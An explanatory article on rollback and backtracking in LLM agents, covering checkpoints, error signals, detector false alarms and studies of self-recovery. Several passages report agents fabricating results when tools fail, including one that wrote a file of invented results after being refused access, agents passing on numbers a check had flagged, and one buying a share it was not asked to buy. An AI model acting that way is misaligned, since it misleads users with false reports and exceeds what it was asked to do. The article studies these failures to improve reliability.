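# Rollback and backtracking in LLM agents: when to return to an earlier state and how far back to go

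## What does it mean for an agent to go back, and why would it need to?

A large language model (LLM) agent works on a task by taking actions, such as editing files, clicking through web pages, running commands or calling online services, and looking at the result before acting again. Some of its actions are wrong. Rollback means returning the agent to an earlier state so that it can continue from there. It is usually called backtracking when the purpose is to try an alternative that was available at that earlier state. Databases and operating systems have long used saved states to recover from crashes. An agent's mistakes spread further than a crash does, because they also become part of the text the agent uses to decide what to do next.

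### The agent loop and what a rollback can touch

An agent runs in a cycle of observing, choosing and acting. *ReAct* (Yao et al., 2022) was an early and influential version of this cycle for language models. At each step, the agent receives an observation, such as the text of a web page or the output of a command. It then chooses an action based on its context cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ), the sequence of all observations o and actions a so far. The program around the model, called the harness, carries out the action and adds the result to the context.

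*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which presents a rollback system for agents, also includes the environment in the loop. Each action moves the environment from state sₜ to state sₜ₊₁ and produces a new observation, and the context grows from cₜ to cₜ₊₁. The environment state is everything the agent's actions can alter, including files, running programs, database records and accounts. The context is the text the model sees. Without rollback, the trajectory (the sequence of states, actions and observations) can only grow. An agent that recognises its own error can append corrective actions, but the error is already in the trajectory and its effects have already occurred.

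Restoring only the context or only the environment can leave the two inconsistent. As Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Planarian*, rewinding a conversation does not undo a database update. Conversely, if the harness restores the files but keeps the whole conversation, the agent reads a history of actions whose effects no longer exist. Zhuang and colleagues therefore save the context and environment at the same moment, as a pair (cₜ, sₜ). Such a saved pair is a checkpoint, and the checkpoint that a rollback returns to is the restore point.

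A third thing to keep track of is memory stored outside the agent's context. An agent restored exactly to an earlier state, context included, has no record of what went wrong and may well repeat the mistake. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) stores lessons from failed attempts in a memory outside the checkpoints, so that a rollback does not erase them. Such a memory may last for one task or much longer. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that carry preferences, permissions and learned procedures from one session to the next, and describes rollback as the rarest capability in the life cycle of that stored state.

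### One mistake, four options

Suppose an agent has to set up a test copy of an online shop. In steps 1 to 3 it downloads the code, installs the libraries and reads the instructions. In step 4 it edits a configuration file and enters the database name "shop_old" instead of "shop_test", the name given in the instructions. No error appears, because a database called "shop_old" exists. In steps 5 to 8 the agent creates tables in that database, loads sample products, writes a nightly backup script and starts the shop. In step 9 it runs the tests, and several fail. It now has four options.

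| Option | Environment state | Context | Steps discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | As it is, mistake included | Keeps growing | 0 |
| Forward repair | Changes through further ordinary actions | Keeps growing, with mistake and repair both visible | 0 |
| Rollback to before step 4 | As it was after step 3 | As it was after step 3 | 6 |
| Restart | As it was at the beginning | As it was at the beginning | 9 |

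Carrying on makes sense if the failing tests have nothing to do with the task. Here they do, and every later step would depend on the wrong database. Forward repair starts with correcting one word in one file. The shop then points to an empty database, while the old one still holds tables that do not belong there and the backup script still copies the old one. The agent has to notice and fix each of these problems. Rolling back to before step 4 removes them all at once, including any the agent has forgotten, provided that the checkpoint covers the database as well as the files.

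The rollback depth is the number of steps between the present and the restore point, which is six in this case. A rollback of depth three would return to a state in which the configuration file is still wrong. A restart is a rollback of maximum depth. It would also undo the mistake, but the agent would have to repeat three steps that were fine. In greedy execution, an agent takes the action that looks best at each step and never restores an earlier state, so it has only the first two options.

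The same pattern occurs in real runs. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that tried at step 2 to move into a code repository's folder. The command failed without a message, so the agent assumed it had worked and built an entire website in the wrong folder. The first error message came at step 23. Across the 1,184 failed runs annotated for the paper, all on a benchmark of command-line tasks, visible signs of trouble typically appeared around step 16, but in half of the runs the agent had already made the decisive error by step 7. An agent may therefore have taken some ten steps that depend on a mistake before it has a reason to consider going back.

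### The arithmetic of long tasks

Even an agent that rarely makes mistakes is likely to make one in a long enough task. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, all N steps succeed with probability pᴺ. At 98% per step, that is about 36% for 50 steps and 13% for 100. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to find the task length at which the chance of a flawless run drops to some level s, which is ln(s)/ln(p), rounded up. For a 50% chance, that length is 35 steps at 98% per step and 69 steps at 99%, so halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task an agent can complete with the same chance of success.

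The formula assumes that the success rate stays constant, that steps are independent, and that a single error ruins the run. None of these assumptions holds in practice, and while some make the formula's estimate too high, others make it too low.

Agents do repair some of their errors; Zhao and colleagues found at least one repaired error in 71% of successful runs. If an agent with a 2% error rate repaired half its errors in time and with no other effect on the run, its effective error rate would be 1%, and its chance of completing 50 steps would rise from 36% to about 60%. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives a slightly richer model, in which a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or permanently lost. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of being lost. If contaminated runs never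 recover, about 10% of runs have not been lost after 100 steps. If they recover with a 25% chance per step, the share is about 60%. The numbers are illustrative, but they show how much can depend on recovery when the rate of new errors stays the same. The model applies whether agents recover by forward repair or by rollback.

The success rate does not stay constant either. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then a new word each turn, and asked for a running total. They rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the earlier totals was wrong. Models were less accurate at turn 100 when the history contained more errors, and larger models were affected too. Past mistakes did not affect models that reason at length before answering. For models that don't reason this way, clearing errors out of the context helps even when the environment is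 undamaged. This benefit looks smaller for reasoning models, at least on a task this simple, so the case for rollback depends more on damage to the environment.

The formula assumes that steps succeed or fail independently, which makes it too pessimistic. Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026), in *APIFlow-Bench*, built chains of up to 20 dependent tasks in which agents call online services, and measured how often 19 models solved each task alone. Multiplying those rates predicted that 41.4% of the 20-task chains would succeed, but 74.4% did. Part of the gap comes from grading, because a chain is marked only on its final task and the earlier steps that the grader treats as essential. The rest plausibly reflects correlation, since a model that does well on the early tasks in an environment tends to do well on the later ones too. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, treats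 independent compounding as a useful baseline, not an established law. It finds instead that runs tend either to go fine or to derail badly, with no reliable way yet to predict which.

Going back would not necessarily rescue most failed runs. Wang and colleagues had a language model read 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems and judge, for each, whether restoring the agents' own state to just before the first fault would have been enough. It judged that this would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so the restored agents would have made the same mistake again. Nobody reran the agents to check these judgments, but the 56 runs are a good reason to doubt that restoring a state is enough when nothing else changes.

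### Backtracking in text and backtracking in an environment

The word "backtracking" is also used for something that happens purely in text. A reasoning model working on a puzzle may write out several steps, notice a contradiction, and write that it will return to an earlier step and try something else. *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (Cai, Wang et al., 2025) defines this as a move from one reasoning state to an earlier one. In a Sudoku, the model gives up a digit it had tentatively placed and resumes from the last valid position. The abandoned attempt usually stays in the text, and the model continues writing after it, having used some extra text and time. How much backtracking is useful depends on the problem. In the paper's training experiments, the best number of backtracks in the example solutions ranged from none for the easiest of three puzzles to five or more for Sudoku.

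A surrounding program can also do the backtracking. In *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023), a state is the problem plus the reasoning steps written so far. The program asks the model to suggest several next steps and rate them, and it can return to an earlier state when a line of thought looks hopeless. Returning is trivial here because the earlier state is text that the program still has.

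Going back may be hard or impossible when an agent has acted on an environment. A thought in ReAct's sense "does not affect the external environment", but a deleted file stays deleted even if the model writes that it is returning to the previous step. Yu and colleagues point out that backtracking along a reasoning path does not specify how to restore the environment, or what to do with observations that the restoration has made false.

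### From depth-first search to agent rollback

Backtracking is much older than language models. Starting in the 1950s, Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon described problem solving as a search through a tree of partial solutions. Depth-first search, a standard way to explore such a tree, follows one branch until it reaches a solution or a dead end. At a dead end, it returns to the nearest earlier point with an untried option. The method assumes that going back takes no work and restores the earlier state exactly, which is true of a chess position in a computer's memory.

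The ReAct loop of 2022 let language models act in an environment but gave them no way to return to an earlier state. One of its characteristic failures was repeating the same thoughts and actions. Two methods from 2023 each addressed part of this problem. Reflexion, by Noah Shinn and colleagues, let an agent write down what had gone wrong in one attempt and read the note in the next, which in the terms used above is a restart with a memory. Tree of Thoughts added a search over partial solutions. On a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24, it raised GPT-4's success rate from 4% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning to 74%. That result came from breadth-first search, which keeps the best few partial solutions at each level, so it is evidence for exploring alternatives more than for backtracking itself.

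In 2024 researchers began applying the idea to environments. Language Agent Tree Search, presented at a conference that year, combined acting with tree search, in which the harness keeps several alternative states and uses a score to choose which to continue from. Later systems were built mainly for recovery. GA-Rollback (2025) returns to earlier states in environments that the harness can replay, and BacktrackAgent (2025) combines an error detector with backtracking in graphical interfaces. WebRollback applies backtracking to web browsing. AgentRewind and Planarian, both from 2026, restore files, and Planarian also restores running programs and reverses some changes in remote services.

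### The decisions in every rollback

Yu and colleagues break recovery down into when to roll back, which state to return to, and what to keep. How the agent returns to that state should also be considered, because the method limits the other choices.

An agent that abandons a branch too early loses an approach that might have worked, and one that waits too long lets the damage grow. Rolling back too little leaves the cause of the failure in place, while rolling back too far discards good work. To go back, the harness may load a saved copy of the state or use replay, which resets the environment and repeats the recorded actions up to the chosen step. Where neither is possible, it may have to take a compensating action, such as refunding a payment. AgentRewind's checkpoints cover only the agent's working folder, so if the agent has sent an email since the restore point, a rollback restores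 the files but cannot unsend the email.

In Yu and colleagues' notation, a rollback of depth k takes the agent from (sₜ, hₜ, M) to (sᵣ, hᵣ, M⁺), where r = t − k. The environment s and the history h return to their earlier values, while the memory M is updated to M⁺. Everything in M⁺ has to be true in the restored environment. In the online shop example, the agent can keep the note "the database must be shop_test", which is still true after the rollback, but not "the sample products are loaded", which was true at step 9 and is false at step 4.

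## How can an agent tell that it has gone wrong?

Before an agent can go back, it needs a signal that a step was wrong. The table lists the available signals, ordered roughly from least to most resources needed. The first three use only information the harness already has. Comparing results with expectations and running tests take extra queries or actions, and a critique takes another model call. A trained judge or a value estimate also needs training data.

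| Signal | What it catches | What it misses or misreads |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit error message | Timeouts, refused access, malformed calls | Wrong results that arrive with a success status |
| Action with no effect | Clicks on dead buttons, commands that change nothing | Wrong actions that do change something; right actions whose effect does not show |
| Repeated action or state cycle | Loops and stalls | Steady progress in the wrong direction; sensible retries |
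| Mismatch between expected and observed result | Plausible but wrong values | Errors that satisfy the expectation |
| Failed test | Broken behaviour that the tests cover | Untested behaviour; the step at which the error began |
| Critique by the same model | Lapses visible in the context, such as a forgotten instruction | Errors that look right from the same information |
| Separately trained judge | Errors like those in its training data | Unfamiliar errors |
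| Numerical value estimate | Runs that are likely to fail, even without a clear error | Which step was wrong and what would fix it |

### Error messages and silent errors

Agents usually notice an explicit error message. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) injected single faults into the tools of six models working on 24 multi-step tasks. When a tool returned an explicit error, such as a timeout, agents treated it as a problem in 91.3% of trials. When it returned a wrong value in the right format, they did so in 58.8%. That figure overstates how well they detect wrong values, because agents also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the call had worked. Reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than non-reasoning models from the same families. An instruction to check every result made no measurable difference in the one pair of models tested with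 it.

A service can report success even when its result is wrong. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) describes an agent that asks an online catalogue how many samples meet two conditions. The documentation gets one filter's name slightly wrong, so the service ignores that filter and counts every sample that meets the other condition. It returns this number with status 200, the web's code for success. Of 15 public research services, 11 failed silently in this or a similar way, and one returned a count 691 times too large.

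Incomplete data has the same effect. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) gives the example of a service that returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, which the agent then reports as "the records". In an experiment from *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026), an agent received half the rows of a table and reported total revenue of $32,000 when the right figure was $48,750. Agents gave a confident wrong answer in 38.3% of runs with truncated data, compared with 15.3% of runs where the system denied them access to a file.

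### Actions without effect and repeated actions

A harness can compare the state before and after an action and raise an alarm if nothing has changed. This check takes little computation, but it only works if the action's effect is visible. *Sentry* (Ji, Lu et al., 2026) gives an example from WebShop, a simulated online shop, where a monitoring rule warned the agent whenever the page stayed the same. In one task, the warning got the agent out of a search loop. In another, the agent had just selected the right product options, but selecting them did not change the page. After the warning, it left the page, lost its selections and bought the product without them.

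To detect loops, a harness can count repeated actions or compare each new state with earlier ones. Counting only exact repeats of an action misses most repetition. After a fault, Kraishan's agents called the same tool at least three times in a row in 12.5% to 22.2% of trials, depending on the fault, but used identical arguments each time in fewer than 2%. A looser rule catches more of these runs but also flags sensible retries after a timeout. A return to an earlier state is stronger evidence of a loop, if the comparison excludes irrelevant changes such as a clock on the page.

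### Expectations and tests

To find a silent error, the harness needs something to compare the result with. SilentGuard, the system that Dip and colleagues built, uses rules that any correct service must satisfy. If N is the number of matching records and C₁ to Cₖ are the conditions, then

N(C₁ ∧ … ∧ Cₖ) + N(C₁ ∧ … ∧ Cₖ₋₁ ∧ ¬Cₖ) = N(C₁ ∧ … ∧ Cₖ₋₁).

If a catalogue holds 120 blood samples, the counts of frozen and unfrozen samples must add up to 120. A service that ignores the "frozen" filter returns 120 for both queries, for a total of 240. The harness sends the extra queries itself, so the check runs even if the agent doesn't suspect an error. The check misses any error that leaves the sum unchanged.

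On tasks with such faults, seven models gave a wrong count in 74.0% of runs without the check. When the harness withheld any number that failed the check, the share fell to 1.7%. The agents then mostly answered that the count could not be determined, and seldom gave the right one. Rollback alone would not have helped, because the fault recurred on every call.

Tests compare what a program does with expectations that someone wrote down earlier. A failed test is good evidence that something is broken, but it does not identify the step that broke it. In the online shop example, the tests failed at step 9 because of a mistake at step 4. Tests can also all pass while the backup script copies the wrong database, if none of them covers that script.

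### Can a model judge its own work?

In a well-known objection to relying on a model's critique of itself, Huang and colleagues argued in 2023 that language models could not yet correct their own reasoning. According to Kaynar and colleagues' summary of the finding, self-correction without external grounding often makes the output worse. A model gets no new information from rereading its own answer.

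Newer experiments support the objection and show how outside evidence changes the results. Dip and colleagues gave one judge model the same task with and without the results of the extra queries. Without those results, about 71% of answers were wrong, whether the harness passed on the verdict as advice or blocked answers the judge rejected. When the judge had the query results, it flagged 82.4% of faulty runs and 13.9% of fault-free runs. Blocking then cut wrong answers to 6.1%, but advice still left 71.2% wrong because agents reported the flagged number anyway in 77.4% of flagged runs.

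Kaynar and colleagues had a similar experience with an early version of their monitor, which asked a strong model whether the agent's final answer was fabricated. Of its 118 vetoes, 46 rejected wrong answers and 39 rejected correct ones. They replaced most of this judgment with code that checks whether the stated values appear in the tool outputs and recomputes totals. The final monitor, which also used a model to supervise individual steps, raised the share of correct answers after a fault from 45.6% to 56.3%. The 2023 objection therefore still applies to a model that only rereads its own text, but much less to one that receives new evidence from the environment.

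### BacktrackAgent: a trained judge for every action

Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *BacktrackAgent*, applied this idea to an agent that operates phone apps. The agent carries out an action, examines the resulting page, and goes back one page if the action looks wrong. It has four modules:

- The generator proposes an action, given the task, the current page, the possible actions on that page and the actions so far.
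- The verifier applies two fixed rules. The action must be valid and executable, and the page must change unless the action declares the task complete.
- The judger, a trained model, sees the pages before and after the action and answers yes or no to whether the action helps with the task.
- The reflector proposes a different action if the verifier or the judger rejects the first. It sees all rejected attempts at this step and the page that the latest one led to.

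In one example, an agent asked to order a black tea latte clicks a recommended matcha latte on the search page. The detection modules reject the product page that opens, so the agent returns to the search page, and the reflector types "black tea latte" into the search box. The agent may revise each step up to three times.

All three trained modules start from the same model, Qwen2-VL-7B, which processes both images and text. Wu and colleagues first trained the generator to imitate recorded solutions, then ran it on the training tasks and collected its mistakes. On Mobile3M, one of their two benchmarks, this gave the judger 259,725 correct actions and 27,463 wrong ones to learn from. The reflector learned from all the wrong actions and a fifth of the correct ones, so that it would also learn to keep a correct action that the judger had rejected. A last round of training used the detectors'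 verdicts to improve the generator and the reflector, with the loss

L = L_g + 0.1 · (1 − pᵛ) + 0.1 · P(judger answers no).

Here L_g is the imitation loss, and pᵛ is 1 if the verifier accepts the action and 0 if it does not.

Mobile3M records 49 apps as a network of pages, so the researchers could look up the page each possible action leads to. BacktrackAgent reached the required final page in 54.11% of Mobile3M's 2,689 test tasks, compared with 46.52% for ReachAgent, the best earlier system. The other benchmark, Auto-UI, records only one route per task. There the detectors saw the current screenshot with the attempted action marked on it, not the next page. BacktrackAgent matched the recorded route at every action in 29.72% of tasks, compared with 25.53% for the best earlier system.

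The researchers also removed parts of the system to measure what each contributed on Mobile3M:

| Version | Task success |
|---|---|
| Generator alone | 48.46% |
| Without the judger | 48.79% |
| Without the verifier | 53.66% |
| Without the last round of training | 52.18% |
| Marked screenshot in place of the real next page | 49.16% |
| Full system | 54.11% |

Nearly all the benefit of backtracking came from the judger, and it almost disappeared when the detectors were not given the real result of an action. The fixed rules added little because the trained generator seldom produced invalid actions. Accuracy fell slightly on typing actions, which barely change the page. The full system took about twice as long per step as the generator alone.

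Out of 1,000 actions on Mobile3M, about 195 were wrong. The detectors flagged only 85 of these, along with 28 correct actions. The reflector fixed 24 of the 85 and made 8 of the 28 wrong. The net gain was 16 correct actions per 1,000, or 1.6 percentage points. Over tasks of about five steps, these gains add up to the larger improvement in task success. The test also favoured backtracking, because returning to a recorded page always works and carries no penalty.

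### From a verdict to a number

Whereas the judger assesses a single action, a value estimate predicts how likely the whole run is to succeed from the current state. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to estimate the probability of failure, using 7,636 steps labelled by whether the run eventually succeeded. Given one step from a failed run and one from a successful run, the model rated the failed run's step as riskier about 94% of the time.

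An estimated probability of failure makes it possible to adjust how cautious the harness is, but someone has to set the threshold for intervening. Vasudev and colleagues undid the latest action whenever the estimate exceeded 60%. They tried thresholds from 40% to 90% with one model on a question-answering benchmark, and the agent did worse at every threshold than with no intervention.

### What a false alarm costs

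Part of the trouble with detectors is that most steps are right. Suppose, with numbers chosen for illustration, that an agent takes 1,000 steps and 5% of them are wrong. A detector flags 80% of the wrong steps and 10% of the right ones. It therefore flags 40 of the 50 wrong steps and 95 of the 950 right ones, so the share of alarms that are real is

40 / (40 + 95) ≈ 30%.

BacktrackAgent's detectors did better. About 75% of their alarms were real, partly because nearly a fifth of the generator's actions were wrong. If the detectors caught the same share of errors and flagged the same share of correct actions for an agent that was wrong only 5% of the time, about 40% of their alarms would be real. So as an agent improves, its detector has to flag a smaller share of correct actions to keep its alarms as reliable.

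How much a false alarm matters depends on what it triggers. In the illustrative example, rechecking every alarm would take 135 extra checks. If the second check had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, 32 real alarms and about 10 false ones would remain, but the two checks together would miss 18 of the 50 errors.

Suppose every alarm triggers a six-step rollback. The 95 false alarms alone would make the agent discard and repeat 570 steps. Even if all six discarded steps were right, the agent would have a 26% chance of getting at least one wrong when repeating them. If the rollback cannot undo everything, repeating the steps may also send a message or make a payment twice.

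Vasudev and colleagues measured this kind of harm. On the question-answering benchmark, undoing single actions reduced one model's success rate from 64% to 38%, while another model stayed at about 70%. Their formula for the change in the success rate is

Δ = p · r − (1 − p) · d,

where p is the share of runs that fail without intervention, r is the share of those that the intervention rescues, and d is the share of otherwise successful runs that it ruins. Intervention helps only if p is greater than d / (r + d). In a pilot on simulated household tasks, r was about 12% and d about 56%, so intervention would help only if more than 82% of runs failed without it. About 89% did, and success rose slightly.

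Adding a warning to the agent's context did about as much damage as undoing an action. A second check therefore does little damage only if it runs outside that context, so that the agent sees no warning until the check has confirmed the problem.

### Sentry: checking the need and the result

Sentry checks both whether an intervention is needed and whether it worked. It runs alongside the agent and examines the current action and the last five rounds of reasoning, action and observation. If the action is invalid, Sentry prompts the agent for a valid one. If the action is valid, Sentry checks for lack of progress, such as a loop, and for reasoning that does not fit the observations. When it finds either problem, it adds to the conversation a diagnosis and up to five relevant lessons from earlier recoveries. This is forward repair, because Sentry does not restore an earlier state.

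After ten more rounds, Sentry stores a new lesson only if it judges that the failure has stopped and the agent is making progress again. It has no access to the benchmark's score, so the method could also work where nobody knows the right answer in advance.

With a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, the average WebShop score rose from 0.170 to 0.468. On 50 software-repair tasks, the share solved rose from 20% to 30%. When Ji and colleagues removed the check for whether the agent needed help and gave it guidance at every scheduled review, the WebShop score dropped to 0.136, below the agent's score without help.

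An agent that recovers after an intervention might have recovered without it. To test this, the researchers copied 200 runs at the moment of intervention and continued each with and without Sentry's guidance. The agent recovered from the immediate failure in 60.5% of runs with guidance and 33.5% without, so it would have recovered from about a third of the failures without help. The final score was higher with guidance in 74 pairs, equal in 101 and lower in 25, so some interventions did harm.

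Sentry used the same model as agent, detector and judge of recovery, so the objection about self-judgment could be raised here too. However, its detector uses recent observations as well as the agent's reasoning. Human annotators agreed with 86.0% of its decisions on whether to intervene and 81.8% of its judgments of recovery.

### How the error reaches the model

Once the harness has detected an error, it has to decide how to present it to the agent. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) tested different ways of doing this on 13 open models, varying where the error appeared, whether the failed call stayed in the context, and whether a sentence of guidance came with it. Some errors were temporary, so the agent should repeat the call. Others required a corrected call, and some could not be fixed, so the agent should stop and tell the user.

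When a temporary error appeared only in the tool's output, five of six models repeated the call in at most 37% of cases. When the harness removed the failed call and described the error in a note attached to the user's earlier message, those five models almost always responded correctly to temporary and fixable errors.

Removing the failed call made two Llama models worse at stopping after unfixable errors. Llama-3.3-70B correctly stopped after 95% of these errors when the harness left the context alone, but after only 2% when the harness removed the failed call and added the note, including its guidance, to the earlier message. The model stopped every time when the harness kept the failed call and put the same note in a new user message after it. In a follow-up with the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, even the instruction "Do not call any tool again" did not help while the note stayed in the earlier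 message. With the two Llama models excluded, the two ways of giving the note performed almost equally on average.

Rolling back to an earlier context also removes the failed call. If the harness then attaches a lesson to an old message, it creates much the same arrangement that caused trouble in the study. Putting the lesson in a new message may be safer, although the study did not test rollback.

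Woo and colleagues then changed the program that runs the models to use the version that keeps the failed call. On ToolMaze, a benchmark of tool failures, success after explicit errors rose by 14.2 percentage points for smaller models and 10.5 for larger ones. Success on Kraishan's tasks did not measurably improve. Detection was probably a limit, since the program's rules selected the right guidance for only 29.8% of explicit errors on ToolMaze. Guidance based on the exact type of each fault raised success by a further 17 to 19 points.

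In a small trial, a data service refused access to a coding agent. The agent reported the problem in all 12 runs with the new form of delivery and in 7 of 12 without it. In the other 5, it wrote a file of invented results.

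## When should an agent carry on, and when should it go back?

When the harness detects an agent's error, restoring an earlier state immediately limits the damage but wastes effort if the agent was about to fix the error anyway. Waiting gives the agent a chance to fix it, but the agent may also make things worse. The choice depends partly on how often agents recover by themselves, and two studies from autumn 2026 seem to disagree about that. In one, agents resolved about half of their errors without help. In the other, the best model fully recovered from 16%.

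### Errors that agents resolve themselves

The higher figure comes from *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026). Its dataset, ReInBench, contains 1,259 recorded runs with 1,403 marked errors. The agent operates a desktop computer with mouse and keyboard in 986 of the runs and works on websites in the other 273. Two language models annotated the errors independently, and three researchers then checked every annotation.

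Self-recovery means that the agent resolves an error on its own as it continues working. In one run, an agent looking for a flight clicks on the browser's address bar instead of the departure field and types "SEA" there. It notices the problem a step later, and three steps after that it reopens the airline's site and resumes the search. Agents showed no sign of having noticed the error in 172 of the 725 cases they resolved. For example, an agent keeps switching between two product pages, then chooses the right product.

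| Agent | Errors | Resolved without help |
|---|---|---|
| Desktop, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 588 | 45.6% |
| Desktop, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 343 | 65.9% |
| Desktop, Kimi K2.5 | 271 | 60.9% |
| Desktop, all three | 1,202 | 54.8% |
| Web, GPT-5 | 201 | 32.8% |

On the same tasks, the newer Claude model recovered more often than the older one (64.4% against 43.8%), but no faster. The gap between desktop and web is harder to interpret because the web figure comes from a single model. The web records also contain no screenshots, so the annotators may have missed some recoveries.

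The median time from error to recovery was two steps on the desktop and three on the web, but a few recoveries took far longer, up to 78 steps on the desktop and 48 on the web. Agents that noticed an error usually did so after about one step, and recovery times varied mostly because of how long the correction took. Waiting three steps therefore gives an agent time to fix at least half of the errors that it will eventually fix, and each further step of waiting leads to fewer additional recoveries.

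Agents can resolve every error and still fail the task. Among the 727 runs with at least one error, agents completed 60.0% of the tasks when they resolved every error, 18.0% when they resolved some and 20.6% when they resolved none. Runs with only some errors resolved had at least two errors each, so their tasks were probably harder, which may explain why agents did no better in them than in runs with none resolved. The figures don't show that resolving errors caused the higher completion rate, since an easy task makes both more likely.

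The same caution applies to a finding about repeated errors. After an agent had recovered from one error, it recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type and 47.5% of later errors of a different type. Duan and colleagues suggest that the agent reuses what it learned the first time. If so, that is a reason to let agents fix their own mistakes, because a rollback removes the experience from the context. However, some types of error are easier to fix than others, and a type that the agent has already fixed is more likely to be an easy one.

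### Predicting which errors will last

If a harness could predict which errors the agent will resolve, it could let the agent carry on after those and intervene after the rest. Duan and colleagues built ReCoF to make this prediction for the three desktop agents. Its only inputs are the task and up to five steps ending with the error, including any screenshots.

ReCoF combines two kinds of judgment. A set of small classifiers, trained on 559 past errors, each gives a score for how likely the error is to remain unresolved. A language model reads the same steps and gives a yes-or-no verdict, a, which is 1 if it expects no recovery and 0 if it expects one. A logistic regression then combines the verdict and the scores. Apart from a rescaling of the inputs, the weight it gives to classifier j is

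wⱼ + (2a − 1) · vⱼ,

which equals wⱼ + vⱼ when the language model expects no recovery and wⱼ − vⱼ when it expects one. The regression can thus learn to trust a classifier more when the language model agrees with it, or less.

The test set had 238 errors from tasks that the classifiers had not seen. The main measure, macro-F1, averages one score for recognising errors that last and another for recognising errors that resolve.

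| Agent's model | Best other method, macro-F1 | ReCoF, macro-F1 | Lasting errors found | Predictions of a lasting error that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68.8 | 73.5 | 75% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.9 | 74.2 | 64% | 72% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 61.7 | 73.0 | 59% | 71% |

These scores are useful but modest. ReCoF correctly predicted whether the agent would recover for 74% to 77% of the errors. Always predicting recovery would have been correct for 56%, 63% and 67% of them for the three agents, in the table's order. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, ReCoF's gain over the next-best method is smaller than the variation between training runs of the regression. ReCoF was also given the step where the error occurred, which a live harness would first have to get from a detector.

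A larger gap is that Duan and colleagues measured whether ReCoF can predict self-recovery but didn't intervene based on its predictions. A rollback may not fix an error that the agent won't resolve by carrying on. For instance, if the agent misunderstands the task, it would repeat the mistake after going back.

### Errors that leave something to repair

The lower figure comes from *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026), which studied agents that call online services and tools. It used three simulated settings: customer service for telephone and banking customers, sequences of requests to software functions, and personal apps such as payments. Ten models with downloadable weights made 4,568 attempts at the tasks. The researchers selected 129 errors from these attempts and saved the state of the environment and the conversation immediately after each one.

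All the errors changed something that still needed repair, usually without producing an error message. In one case, an agent enabled roaming on the wrong phone line and the tool reported success. Twelve models then continued from these saved points under four conditions, producing 5,760 continuations. In the first condition, the model received no help. In the second, it was told that an earlier action was a mistake, and in the third, it was also told which action. In the fourth, it received a repair plan that explained what the action had changed and, where the researchers had verified a way to undo it, how to do so.

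A recovery counted as complete only if the agent corrected the error, finished the task and left protected data intact. In customer service, it also had to tell the user about the error, make no false claims and follow the company's policy.

| Help | GPT-6.1-sol: corrected | GPT-6.1-sol: fully recovered | All models: corrected | All models: fully recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 16% | 2% | 2% |
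| Notice | 21% | 15% | 2% | 2% |
| Notice and location | 27% | 16% | 2% | 2% |
| Repair plan | 43% | 27% | 11% | 5% |

GPT-6.1-sol was the best model, though it was tested only on customer service and the software functions. For most of the others, a notice that something was wrong, or the location of the error, made almost no difference. In runs without a plan on customer-service errors known to be fixable, GPT-6.1-sol told the user about the error 74% of the time. No other model did so more than 6% of the time, even though two thirds of those runs included a notice.

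Some of the failures were unavoidable. Before testing any model, Dokme and colleagues tried to establish whether each error could be fixed with the operations the environment allowed. They carried out a working fix for 57 errors, proved from the environment's code that 15 had no fix, and could not determine whether the other 57 were fixable. No run corrected any of the 15 unfixable errors, and the models corrected only four of the undetermined ones. Of the 57 errors with a working fix, 12 were not corrected by any model under any condition. With a plan, GPT-6.1-sol corrected 81% of the fixable errors in the two settings where it ran and fully recovered from 54%. Six of the twelve models fully recovered from fewer than 10%.

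"Impossible" here means that no operation can fully restore the original state. In one example, a user asked the agent to add a company's stock to a watchlist, and the agent bought a share instead. The agent could cancel the order, but no operation could remove it from the trading records.

None of the agents had a rollback tool, so they had to repair forward. The low figures are therefore weak evidence of how well they would have done from a restored state. In the simulation, a harness that restored the records from before the purchase would have removed the order too, but a real stock exchange would not allow that.

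Another experiment comes closer to rollback. For 18 fixable errors on software functions, the harness corrected the error, added the correction to the history and let ten models continue. Task success was 44.4 percentage points higher than when the models continued unaided. The harness repaired the state with ordinary calls rather than by restoring a saved copy, but the result suggests that many models can finish the task once the damage has been repaired for them. In 20 of 180 runs, however, the agent undid the repair at least once.

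### Why the two figures differ

The two studies looked at different errors. ReInBench includes interface slips, such as typing in the wrong field, whose effects are often visible on the next screen. It also includes loops that end when the agent moves on. Dokme and colleagues selected only errors that changed stored data and still needed repair. They excluded failed tool calls, which an agent would notice most easily. The studies also used different models and scoring. Most of the continuations started from another model's history, and many of the models were small. An agent that fixed the error could still fail for leaving the task unfinished or not telling the user.

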